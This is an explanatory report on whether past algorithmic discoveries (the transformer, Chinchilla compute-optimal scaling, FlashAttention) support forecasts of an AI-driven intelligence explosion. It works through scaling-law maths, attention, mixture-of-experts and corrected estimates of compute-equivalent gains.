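# The transformer, Chinchilla scaling and FlashAttention as evidence for an intelligence explosion

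## Algorithmic discoveries and the argument built on them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and so make AI progress far faster. One argument for expecting such a period draws on past algorithmic discoveries like the transformer, Chinchilla scaling and FlashAttention. The transformer is a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most large language models still use. Chinchilla scaling, which the AI company DeepMind published in 2022, is a rule for dividing a training budget between model size and the amount of training text. FlashAttention, also from 2022, runs the transformer's central calculation faster on graphics chips. Each let developers get more from the same hardware. Some forecasters argue that more such discoveries would produce AI systems able to do AI research, and that those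 systems would then make further discoveries ever faster.

Chan, Winter and colleagues write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that preliminary evidence suggests this is possible. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. But *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that experts have reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off as AI takes on more of the research.

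### What training a language model involves

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model's predictions depend on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers; large models have billions of them. The parameters start out random, so the predictions are useless before training. Training software feeds the model text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

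Loss is the average size of that error, so lower is better. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was one in four, and about 0.69 if it was one in two.

Researchers count the work of training in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and the total over a whole training run is the run's training compute. A common approximation is

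$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections costs roughly four operations more. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

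Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow, and a formula fitted to that pattern is a scaling law. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from the version in the Chinchilla paper:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. $E$ is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little text. Both shrink more and more slowly as $N$ and $D$ grow, so developers have had to multiply their budgets to keep making progress.

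All of this describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. In post-training, which comes afterwards, developers train the model to follow instructions, give answers that people rate highly, or solve math and programming problems that a computer can check automatically. Post-training can change what a model is useful for without much changing how well it predicts ordinary text, and Ho and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their measurements.

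### How to measure a better method

Researchers usually express an improvement in training methods in terms of computing power. Loss alone is an awkward measure, because a drop of 0.05 means little to anyone outside the field and is harder to achieve at some levels of loss than at others.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines software progress as using better algorithms or data to reach the same capability with less training compute, or equivalently, to reach greater capability with the same training compute. Much of the literature calls this "algorithmic progress", which Epoch AI considers a bit of a misnomer because cleaner or better-chosen training text also counts.

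The compute-equivalent gain of a discovery is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. As Josephson (2025) explains in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a gain of 2 means reaching the same loss with half the compute. His team at the University of Chicago estimated such gains by building a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, with and without particular techniques and comparing the loss on the same collection of web text.

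Take a method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute. The old method needed $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to get to some loss, say 2.0, and the new one needs $1 \times 10^{23}$. The compute-equivalent gain is 3. The developer can now do one of two things with the saving:

- Train to the same loss of 2.0 for $1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and keep the other two-thirds of the budget.
- Spend the full $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP anyway. If the gain is still 3 at this larger scale, the result is a model as good as the old method would have produced with $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

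Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a fixed older method. The training run used $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP with a gain of 3, so its effective compute was $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

Companies use algorithmic savings both to make existing models cheaper and to build better ones, though they generally prefer to build better ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two examples from OpenAI's older models. The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly provided similar performance at lower cost, while the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 added new abilities. This preference matters for the argument about an intelligence explosion because cheaper training of existing models would not by itself produce more capable ones.

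A discovery is scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain changes with training compute, usually by growing. In the example, the gain was 3 at both budgets, but another discovery might be worth 3 times the compute in a small training run and 10 times in a large one. A single number then means little without the scale. Other improvements are hard to convert into compute at all. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying GPT-3.5 to hold informative conversations and giving it a simple interface, and Forethought sees no obvious way to express that as a saving in compute.

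### Three kinds of discovery

The transformer, Chinchilla scaling and FlashAttention all count as algorithmic progress in the loose sense, but they save money in different ways.

The transformer is a new architecture, meaning a new layout for the network's calculations. Before it, strong language models were often LSTMs ("long short-term memory" networks), which read text one token at a time and keep a running summary of earlier tokens. A transformer instead uses an operation called attention, which lets its calculation for each token draw directly on the tokens before it. The relationship between compute and loss can vary with the architecture, and the transformer's gain is a lower loss for the same number of FLOP.

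Chinchilla scaling left the architecture alone. It changed how developers divide a fixed budget. Since $C \approx 6ND$, a developer with $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to spend could train a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or a model of 25 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Both runs cost the same, yet the scaling law gives them different losses, and for any budget some division between $N$ and $D$ is best. Developers had been following an earlier rule, from researchers at OpenAI in 2020, which favoured models that were too large for the amount of text they saw. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, describes the 2022 result as the correction of one mistake in settings that were otherwise close to optimal all along. (Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, cheerfully admits that he has never trained a language model, and draws on other people's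 experiments for most of this.)

FlashAttention produces the same attention results, apart from tiny rounding differences, but moves less data back and forth within the chip's memory, so the chip spends less time waiting. It changes neither the model's design nor the division of the compute budget. Byrnes classes it under "optimizations", work that doesn't show up in a FLOP count but matters just as much for cost.

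Suppose, for example, that better code lets a training run achieve 45% of a chip's theoretical top speed instead of 30%. A run that took 30 days now takes 20, so the developer pays for a third fewer chip-hours. Yet the run performs the same number of operations and ends at the same loss. The gain is a factor of 1.5 in chip-hours, but there is no gain in FLOP. Any estimate of past progress based on training compute in FLOP will therefore leave out most of what FlashAttention did, while an estimate based on the price of a finished model will include it.

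### From past discoveries to an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good did not separate better programs from better chips, but more recent writers do. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops in which AI improves software, improves the design of chips, or builds more chips.

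All three authors worked on that paper at Forethought, a research organisation whose other 2025 report concentrates on software. That report defines a software intelligence explosion as accelerating AI progress that continues with a constant amount of computer hardware, once AI systems have automated AI research and development. "Accelerating" means that each doubling of software capacity takes less time than the one before. Forethought expects hardware to keep growing, but holds it constant to examine whether software improvements alone could sustain the acceleration.

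Chan and colleagues use a looser definition of an intelligence explosion, which requires only that AI compress years of ordinary progress into months or less. If automation made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, three years of progress would take less than four months. That would meet their definition, but it would not be a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's sense because progress would not keep accelerating.

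The argument from past discoveries has four steps:

1. Past discoveries produced large gains. Ho and colleagues, for instance, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.
2. More of them would yield systems that can do AI research. Each discovery raises effective compute, and more effective compute has so far meant more capable models. At some point, on this view, a model could do everything that a researcher at an AI company does at a computer.
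3. Those systems would make further discoveries faster. A company could run a great many copies at once, and each discovery would let it run more copies, or better ones.
4. This can happen without much more hardware. New software can go to work on the chips that a company already owns.

The second step does not require AI systems to invent the next transformer unaided. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark treats the transformer as one of the rare ideas that change a field. He says most progress comes from enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks, fixing it and enlarging it again. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because it could improve itself through engineering, though more slowly than with such ideas. A supporter of the argument can therefore expect either a few more major ideas or a long accumulation of small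 improvements.

The third step depends heavily on the number of copies, which Chan and colleagues estimate from computing power. OpenAI alone has enough to generate on the order of $10^{13}$ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about $5 \times 10^{5}$ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues count this as one researcher's working day, and dividing OpenAI's daily tokens by it gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ now. The calculation assumes that a system as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do.

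A large workforce would speed research up once. For research to keep accelerating, the new discoveries must enlarge the workforce faster than the remaining discoveries get harder to find. Economists express this balance through the returns to research, $r$, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, presents an earlier version of the argument. He envisages hundreds of millions of automated researchers compressing a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He takes a decade's progress to be at least five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, which is equivalent to a gain of about 3.2 times a year for ten years.

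The fourth step depends on how fast the software loop runs. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months. Improvements in post-training take much less time. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The fourth step is also the one that an intelligence explosion in general could happen without. Davidson and colleagues argue that if software alone is too weak to sustain the acceleration, AI systems that also improve chip design, or eventually build the chips, might still sustain it, though the explosion would probably be less sudden.

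## The transformer

### Reading one token at a time

LSTMs are a type of recurrent network, and in the mid-2010s most strong translation systems were recurrent too. A recurrent network applies the same calculation to each token in turn. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, the network computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $h_t$, the hidden state, is a list of numbers of fixed length that has to represent everything read so far. An LSTM also has an additional memory and a set of "gates", which are multipliers between 0 and 1. At each step, one gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, another sets how much new information to add, and a third sets how much of the memory to pass on to the hidden state. If the first gate stays close to 1, a piece of information can survive for many steps. Simpler recurrent networks lost it much sooner.

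The chain of steps makes training slow. The network can't compute $h_{500}$ until it has $h_{499}$, which depends on $h_{498}$, and so on back to the start. Graphics chips (GPUs) are fast because they do thousands of multiplications at once, but the chain gives them little to do at any one moment. Developers could process many texts side by side, but *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the Google paper that introduced the transformer, points out that memory limits how many long texts fit on a chip together.

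The chain also makes it hard to connect distant words. Information from the first token reaches the five-hundredth only if it survives 499 updates, and the corrections made during training have to travel back along the same path. The problem was particularly severe in early neural translation systems. One network, the encoder, compressed the source sentence into a list of numbers whose length was the same for six words as for 60, and another, the decoder, wrote the translation from that list.

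*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed this bottleneck with attention. Its decoder could draw on the encoder's state at every source word, using weights calculated afresh for each word of the translation. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) added attention to an English-to-German system and gained 2.8 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely machine translations match human ones. This was about twice the gain from either of two other improvements it tested. Both papers still used recurrent networks, with their chain of steps, whereas the transformer uses attention without recurrence.

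### Self-attention step by step

Self-attention is attention within a single text. Each token enters a layer as a vector, a list of numbers, and leaves with a new vector that includes information from other tokens. The calculation for one token goes like this:

1. Multiply each token's vector by three matrices of learned parameters to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the information that would be useful at this position, the key represents the kind of information a token has, and the value is the information itself.
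2. Take the dot product of this token's query with each token's key. That means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A higher score means a closer match.
3. Divide every score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key.
4. Apply the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to 1.
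5. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add them together.

If the rows of the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, the whole procedure fits in one formula:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

In the three-token text "Alice lost her", with $d = 4$, the query for "her" might be (2, 0, 1, 1). Real models learn these numbers and use much longer vectors.

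| Token | Key | Value | Dot product with the query for "her" | Divided by $\sqrt{4}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| lost | (0, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 10) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |
| her | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The output for "her" is the weighted sum of the values, about (7.1, 2.9). It consists mostly of information from "Alice", which helps predict what Alice lost.

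A language model must not use "her" in its calculation for "lost", because "her" is the token it has to predict there. The software therefore sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. If the query for "lost" is (1, 1, 0, 0), the weights are 0.62 on "Alice" and 0.38 on "lost" itself, and the output is about (6.2, 3.8). "Alice" is the first token, so all of its weight is on itself. None of these three calculations depends on the result of another, so a chip can do them all at the same time.

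Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Without the division, the weights for "her" would have been 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With longer vectors, nearly all the weight could land on one token, and small changes to the scores would then hardly affect the output. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this would leave training with almost no signal for improving the scores.

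Each layer of the base model ran eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side and combined the results. Every head had its own matrices, so different heads could pick up different relationships between words. Two heads, for example, appeared to link "its" to the noun it referred to. Token vectors had 512 entries and each head worked with 64, so all eight together took about as much computation as one full-sized head. A version with one head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and a version with 32 heads also did worse.

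The formula doesn't account for word order, so rearranging the earlier tokens would leave the output for "her" unchanged, and "dog bites man" would look the same as "man bites dog". The team fixed this by adding a different pattern of sines and cosines to the token vector at each position. Learned position vectors worked about equally well.

After attention, each token's vector goes through a feed-forward network, which is two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function between them. Attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward network processes each token separately. The model adds each part's output to its input, called a residual connection, so that information can also pass through a layer unchanged. The 2017 transformer had an encoder and a decoder with six layers each.

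### Fewer steps, but quadratic cost

Vaswani and colleagues compared self-attention with recurrent layers and with convolutional layers, which combine each token with a window of $k$ neighbours. In the table, which omits constant factors, $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is now the length of a token's vector.

| Layer | Steps that must happen in sequence | Operations | Longest path between two tokens |
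|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 1 | $n^2 d$ | 1 |
| Recurrent | $n$ | $n d^2$ | $n$ |
| Convolutional | 1 | $k n d^2$ | $\log_k n$ |

An LSTM with eight layers needs at least 2,007 sequential steps to read 2,000 tokens, even if the upper layers start as soon as they can. A transformer with eight layers processes all 2,000 tokens in eight sequential steps, one per layer. This advantage applies to training, where the whole text is available from the start. When generating text, a transformer still has to produce one token at a time, because each new token is part of the input for the next.

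Self-attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. A self-attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. For a 50-token sentence and vectors of 512 entries, $n^2 d$ is 1.3 million and $n d^2$ is 13 million, so self-attention needs about a tenth as much computation. For a document of 100,000 tokens, it needs about 200 times as much. This quadratic growth hardly mattered for translating single sentences, but it has motivated much of the later work on attention.

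### The 2017 translation results

The team trained transformers on a standard collection of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and another of 36 million English–French pairs. They used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours to train, and the big model, with 213 million, took three and a half days.

On English to German, the base model scored 27.3 BLEU and the big model 28.4, compared with a previous best of 26.36. On English to French, the big model scored 41.8, compared with a previous best of 41.29. (The French score is 41.0 in one place in the paper's text, but 41.8 in the abstract and results table.) The base model scored 38.1 on French, below every earlier system in the table. With little tuning, a four-layer transformer also came close to the best systems at a task other than translation, working out the grammatical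 structure of English sentences.

Ensembles of ConvS2S, a convolutional translation system, held both earlier records. An ensemble combines the predictions of separately trained models. Like the transformer, ConvS2S had no recurrent chain. Another rival was GNMT, an LSTM system that Google researchers had described in 2016. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which included both GNMT and the transformer in its standard tests of training speed, says GNMT had eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers.

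Vaswani and colleagues also estimated the training compute of each system by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and an assumed speed for each GPU. The base model comes to 43,200 seconds × 8 GPUs × $9.5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per second, or $3.3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and the big model to $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. This method effectively measures chip time. If a recurrent network left its chips idle for part of the run, the estimate includes operations that never happened. Some of the transformer's apparent saving in FLOP may therefore be a saving in chip-hours.

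### Was the gain 20 to 50 times?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use these figures to estimate that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain was between 20 and 50. For the lower end, they divide $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which they give as the training compute of the best earlier English-to-French system, by the base transformer's $3.3 \times 10^{18}$. For the upper end, they divide the ConvS2S ensemble's $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP by the big transformer's $2.3 \times 10^{19}$. Josephson, whose Chicago team built the small versions of GPT-2, is a co-author.

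The original table lists $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ under English to German, so the paper has the wrong language pair. The correction matters because the base transformer lost to every listed rival on French, and a ratio based on French would not have shown a gain at all. On German the calculation works, but the rival is again the ConvS2S ensemble. The best single rival in both languages was a 2017 system that added mixture-of-experts layers, explained below, to an LSTM. Using that system instead gives much smaller ratios:

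| Language pair | Transformer (BLEU) | Rival (BLEU) | Ratio of training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | Base (27.3) | ConvS2S ensemble (26.36) | 23 |
| English–German | Base (27.3) | Best single rival (26.03) | 6 |
| English–French | Big (41.8) | ConvS2S ensemble (41.29) | 52 |
| English–French | Big (41.8) | Best single rival (40.56) | 5 |

The ConvS2S ensemble took eight times as much compute to train as the single ConvS2S model and gained only about one BLEU point in each language. One larger model trained with the same compute as the ensemble might have done better. On the other hand, the transformer scored higher than the rival model in every row, so even the ratios of 5 and 6 underestimate how much more compute the rival would have needed to match it. The table supports a gain of more than about 5 times, and of 20 to 50 times only if ensembles were the best available way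 to use more compute.

Ho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from different evidence. They fitted a scaling law to 103 transformers and 127 other language models and estimated a gain of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). They also cite a figure of 61 from Hernandez and Brown (2020), but that compares the transformer with a 2014 translation system and so includes three years of other improvements. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs depends on scale.

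### Where the design came from and what followed

Most of the transformer's parts already existed, including attention. Residual connections came from image recognition, and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers in each layer within a stable range, dated from 2016. A 2016 model for comparing sentences had used attention without a recurrent network. One of its creators, Jakob Uszkoreit, then proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, and became an author of the 2017 paper. That paper showed for the first time that a full translation system could work better without recurrence.

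GPUs influenced the details of the transformer's design. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio calculated their attention scores with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products because highly optimised code for multiplying matrices made them much faster in practice, though the theoretical complexity was similar. The final training runs were small even for 2017, but they came after a long search through other variants.

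Researchers soon simplified the design by dropping the encoder. A translation system needs one to process the source sentence, but a language model only has to continue a text, which the decoder can do alone. In training, a "decoder-only" transformer predicts, in one pass, what comes next at every position in a text, and each prediction is checked against the actual text. The earliest example in Ho and colleagues' data is a 2018 model by Baevski and Auli. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 have the same basic form, as do recent open models such as Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*.

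### Making large budgets usable

A compute-equivalent gain is only meaningful if the old method could have used the larger budget, which is doubtful for LSTMs. An LSTM processes a 2,000-token text in 2,000 steps, each dependent on the one before, and ten times as many chips can't shorten that sequence. The extra chips can process more texts at once, but only up to a point, and training may still take too long to be practical. A transformer layer, by contrast, consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which developers can divide among many chips.

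Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that their estimate of 7.2 may be too low, since the transformer may also have helped developers use some of the later growth in compute productively. Their comparison of a 2016 LSTM with a 2018 transformer could understate the transformer's contribution for the same reason. They attribute 79% of the improvement to the larger number of parameters and only about 21% to better algorithms. This method counts the extra parameters as scaling, even if developers could only make good use of them because of the new architecture.

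The transformer is an imperfect precedent for a software intelligence explosion because some of its benefit came from letting developers use compute they acquired after 2017. If the stock of chips stayed fixed, as in Forethought's definition, a similar discovery would still save compute, but developers would not have a growing supply of compute to use with it.

### What current models have kept

The transformer's overall structure is still recognisable nine years later, but developers have replaced or modified nearly every part. The largest changes in 2025 and 2026 were to attention and the feed-forward networks.

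The best evidence on attention comes from open models, since companies publish less about closed ones. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 59 model releases from 2022 to September 2026 and could classify 58 of them. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of attention or memory, compared with nine of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026. The share clearly rose, but the proportions are only a rough guide because the researchers picked the models by hand.

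The simplest modification is to share keys and values between heads, which reduces the data a model must store and read while generating text. In a 2019 experiment that Sanderson and colleagues describe, sharing one set among all heads cut the decoder's time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, with almost no change in translation quality. Other models restrict attention to nearby tokens in most layers. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a September 2026 model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, does this in 60 of its 70 attention layers.

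More surprisingly, recurrence has returned. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, lists 69 layers that use "Kimi Delta Attention" and 24 that use a compressed form of ordinary attention. A Kimi Delta Attention layer carries a memory of fixed size from token to token, much as an LSTM does, so the computation per token does not grow with the length of the text. Unlike an LSTM's updates, its updates can be processed largely in parallel during training. But a fixed memory cannot preserve every token separately. All 11 leading open models that Tan and colleagues examined in September 2026 still had some layers that look up individual earlier tokens, as the 2017 model did. One of them, K2-Horizon, used full attention in every layer.

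Developers have also changed how transformers encode position. Many models now use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are, so the model does not have to compute that distance from their absolute positions.

In a mixture-of-experts layer, many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single large one, and only a few of them process each token. A small router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a score for every expert. The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by a softmax over their scores. For example, if a layer uses two experts per token and the best two score 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Routers can end up sending most tokens to a few experts, which leaves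 the others poorly trained, so developers add corrections that spread tokens more evenly.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion for each token, because it selects 16 of its 896 experts. In the approximation $C \approx 6ND$, $N$ is the number of parameters used per token, so training takes about one twenty-seventh of the compute it would take if every token used all of them. All the parameters must still be held in memory, spread over many chips that constantly exchange data.

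Early mixture-of-experts transformers used fewer experts per token than later ones. Google's GShard (2020) used two, while Kimi K2 (2025) used eight of its 384. By 2026, large models usually had many small experts with a handful active per token, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes that closed model, then the company's most advanced, as a mixture-of-experts transformer and cites the 2017 paper.

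Google's open Gemma 4 family includes models with and without a mixture of experts. Raschka reports in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that the mixture-of-experts version uses 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token. It scores 82.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. A 31-billion-parameter version without experts scores 85.2 but uses about eight times as many parameters per token.

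*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports Moonshot AI's claim that Kimi K3's changes made its training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. That figure combines the effects of new attention layers, redesigned residual connections, a smaller share of active experts, and better data and training methods.

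## Chinchilla and the division of a training budget

Training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. On a fixed compute budget, doubling a model's size therefore means training it on half as much text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) asked which combination of $N$ and $D$ gives the lowest loss for a given budget. They trained a model called Chinchilla to test their answer.

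### Finding the best division

The paper's scaling law, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, has one term for the error from too few parameters and one for the error from too little text. With a fixed budget, $D = C/(6N)$, and the loss depends on $N$ alone:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger $N$ shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

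$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At that point, making the model 1% larger reduces one error by as much as the loss of 1% of the text increases the other. Combining this condition with the budget gives the best values:

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

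If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both exponents are 0.5. With a budget 100 times as large, a model should then have 10 times as many parameters and train on 10 times as much text, which keeps the number of tokens per parameter the same. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of parameters should grow faster than the amount of text.

### The 2020 rule and the 2022 rule

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had already given a different answer. They trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, and concluded that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of text only as $C^{0.27}$. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's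 Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, trained on even less text, about half a token per parameter.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noted that their rule increased the amount of training text so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below the minimum their own results implied for that much text. They estimated that this would happen at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, or $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and wrote that the laws must break down by then. Gopher used about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is within that range.

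DeepMind's team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. It estimated the best division in three ways:

- **Training curves.** The team trained each model size for four different lengths of time. For 1,500 levels of compute, it then found which run had the lowest loss at that level. The best model size grew as $C^{0.50}$.
- **Fixed budgets.** The team chose nine budgets between $6 \times 10^{18}$ and $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and trained models of many sizes with each. Plotting loss against model size gave a valley for every budget, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. The exponent was 0.49.
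- **A fitted formula.** The team fitted $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the final losses of all these runs and calculated the optimum as above. The exponent was 0.46.

All three results mean that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. The experiments with fixed budgets gave similar exponents on two other datasets, 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code. The researchers also compared the two rules at $10^{21}$ FLOP, where the optimal size was 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion under the new one. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one had the lower final loss.

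### Chinchilla against Gopher

For Gopher's budget, the three methods put the optimal model size at 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose 70 billion and trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.1 for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal, though $6ND$ gives $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for Gopher and $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ for Chinchilla.

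| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension, high-school level) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

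Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. It also predicted text better in all 19 parts of the Pile, a collection that includes web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The team put less weight on the Pile result because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material.

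Besides model size and the amount of text, Chinchilla's training also differed in using a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and storing the parameters more precisely. In a separate test on a model with 680 million parameters, these two changes alone clearly lowered the loss. Some of Chinchilla's lead therefore came from them, but the benchmark scores can't show how much because there are only two large runs to compare.

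### How much compute the better division saved

The fitted formula can isolate the effect of the division. With the published constants, it becomes

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

and the predicted losses are:

$$\text{Gopher: } 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993$$

$$\text{Chinchilla: } 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937$$

Gopher's error from limited text is almost five times its error from limited parameters, so it had too little text for its size. For the same loss of 1.993, the condition for the compute optimum splits the reducible error of 0.303 into 0.137 from limited parameters and 0.166 from limited text. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives 16 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which require $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute. Gopher used 3.9 times as much.

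That figure depends on constants that turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the position and colour of each dot in one of the original paper's charts. They refitted the formula without five outliers, and their constants ($E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $\beta = 0.3658$) matched the data much better.

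The original fit had two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it had found the best constants, because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this small change in the exponent shifts the third term by about 13%.

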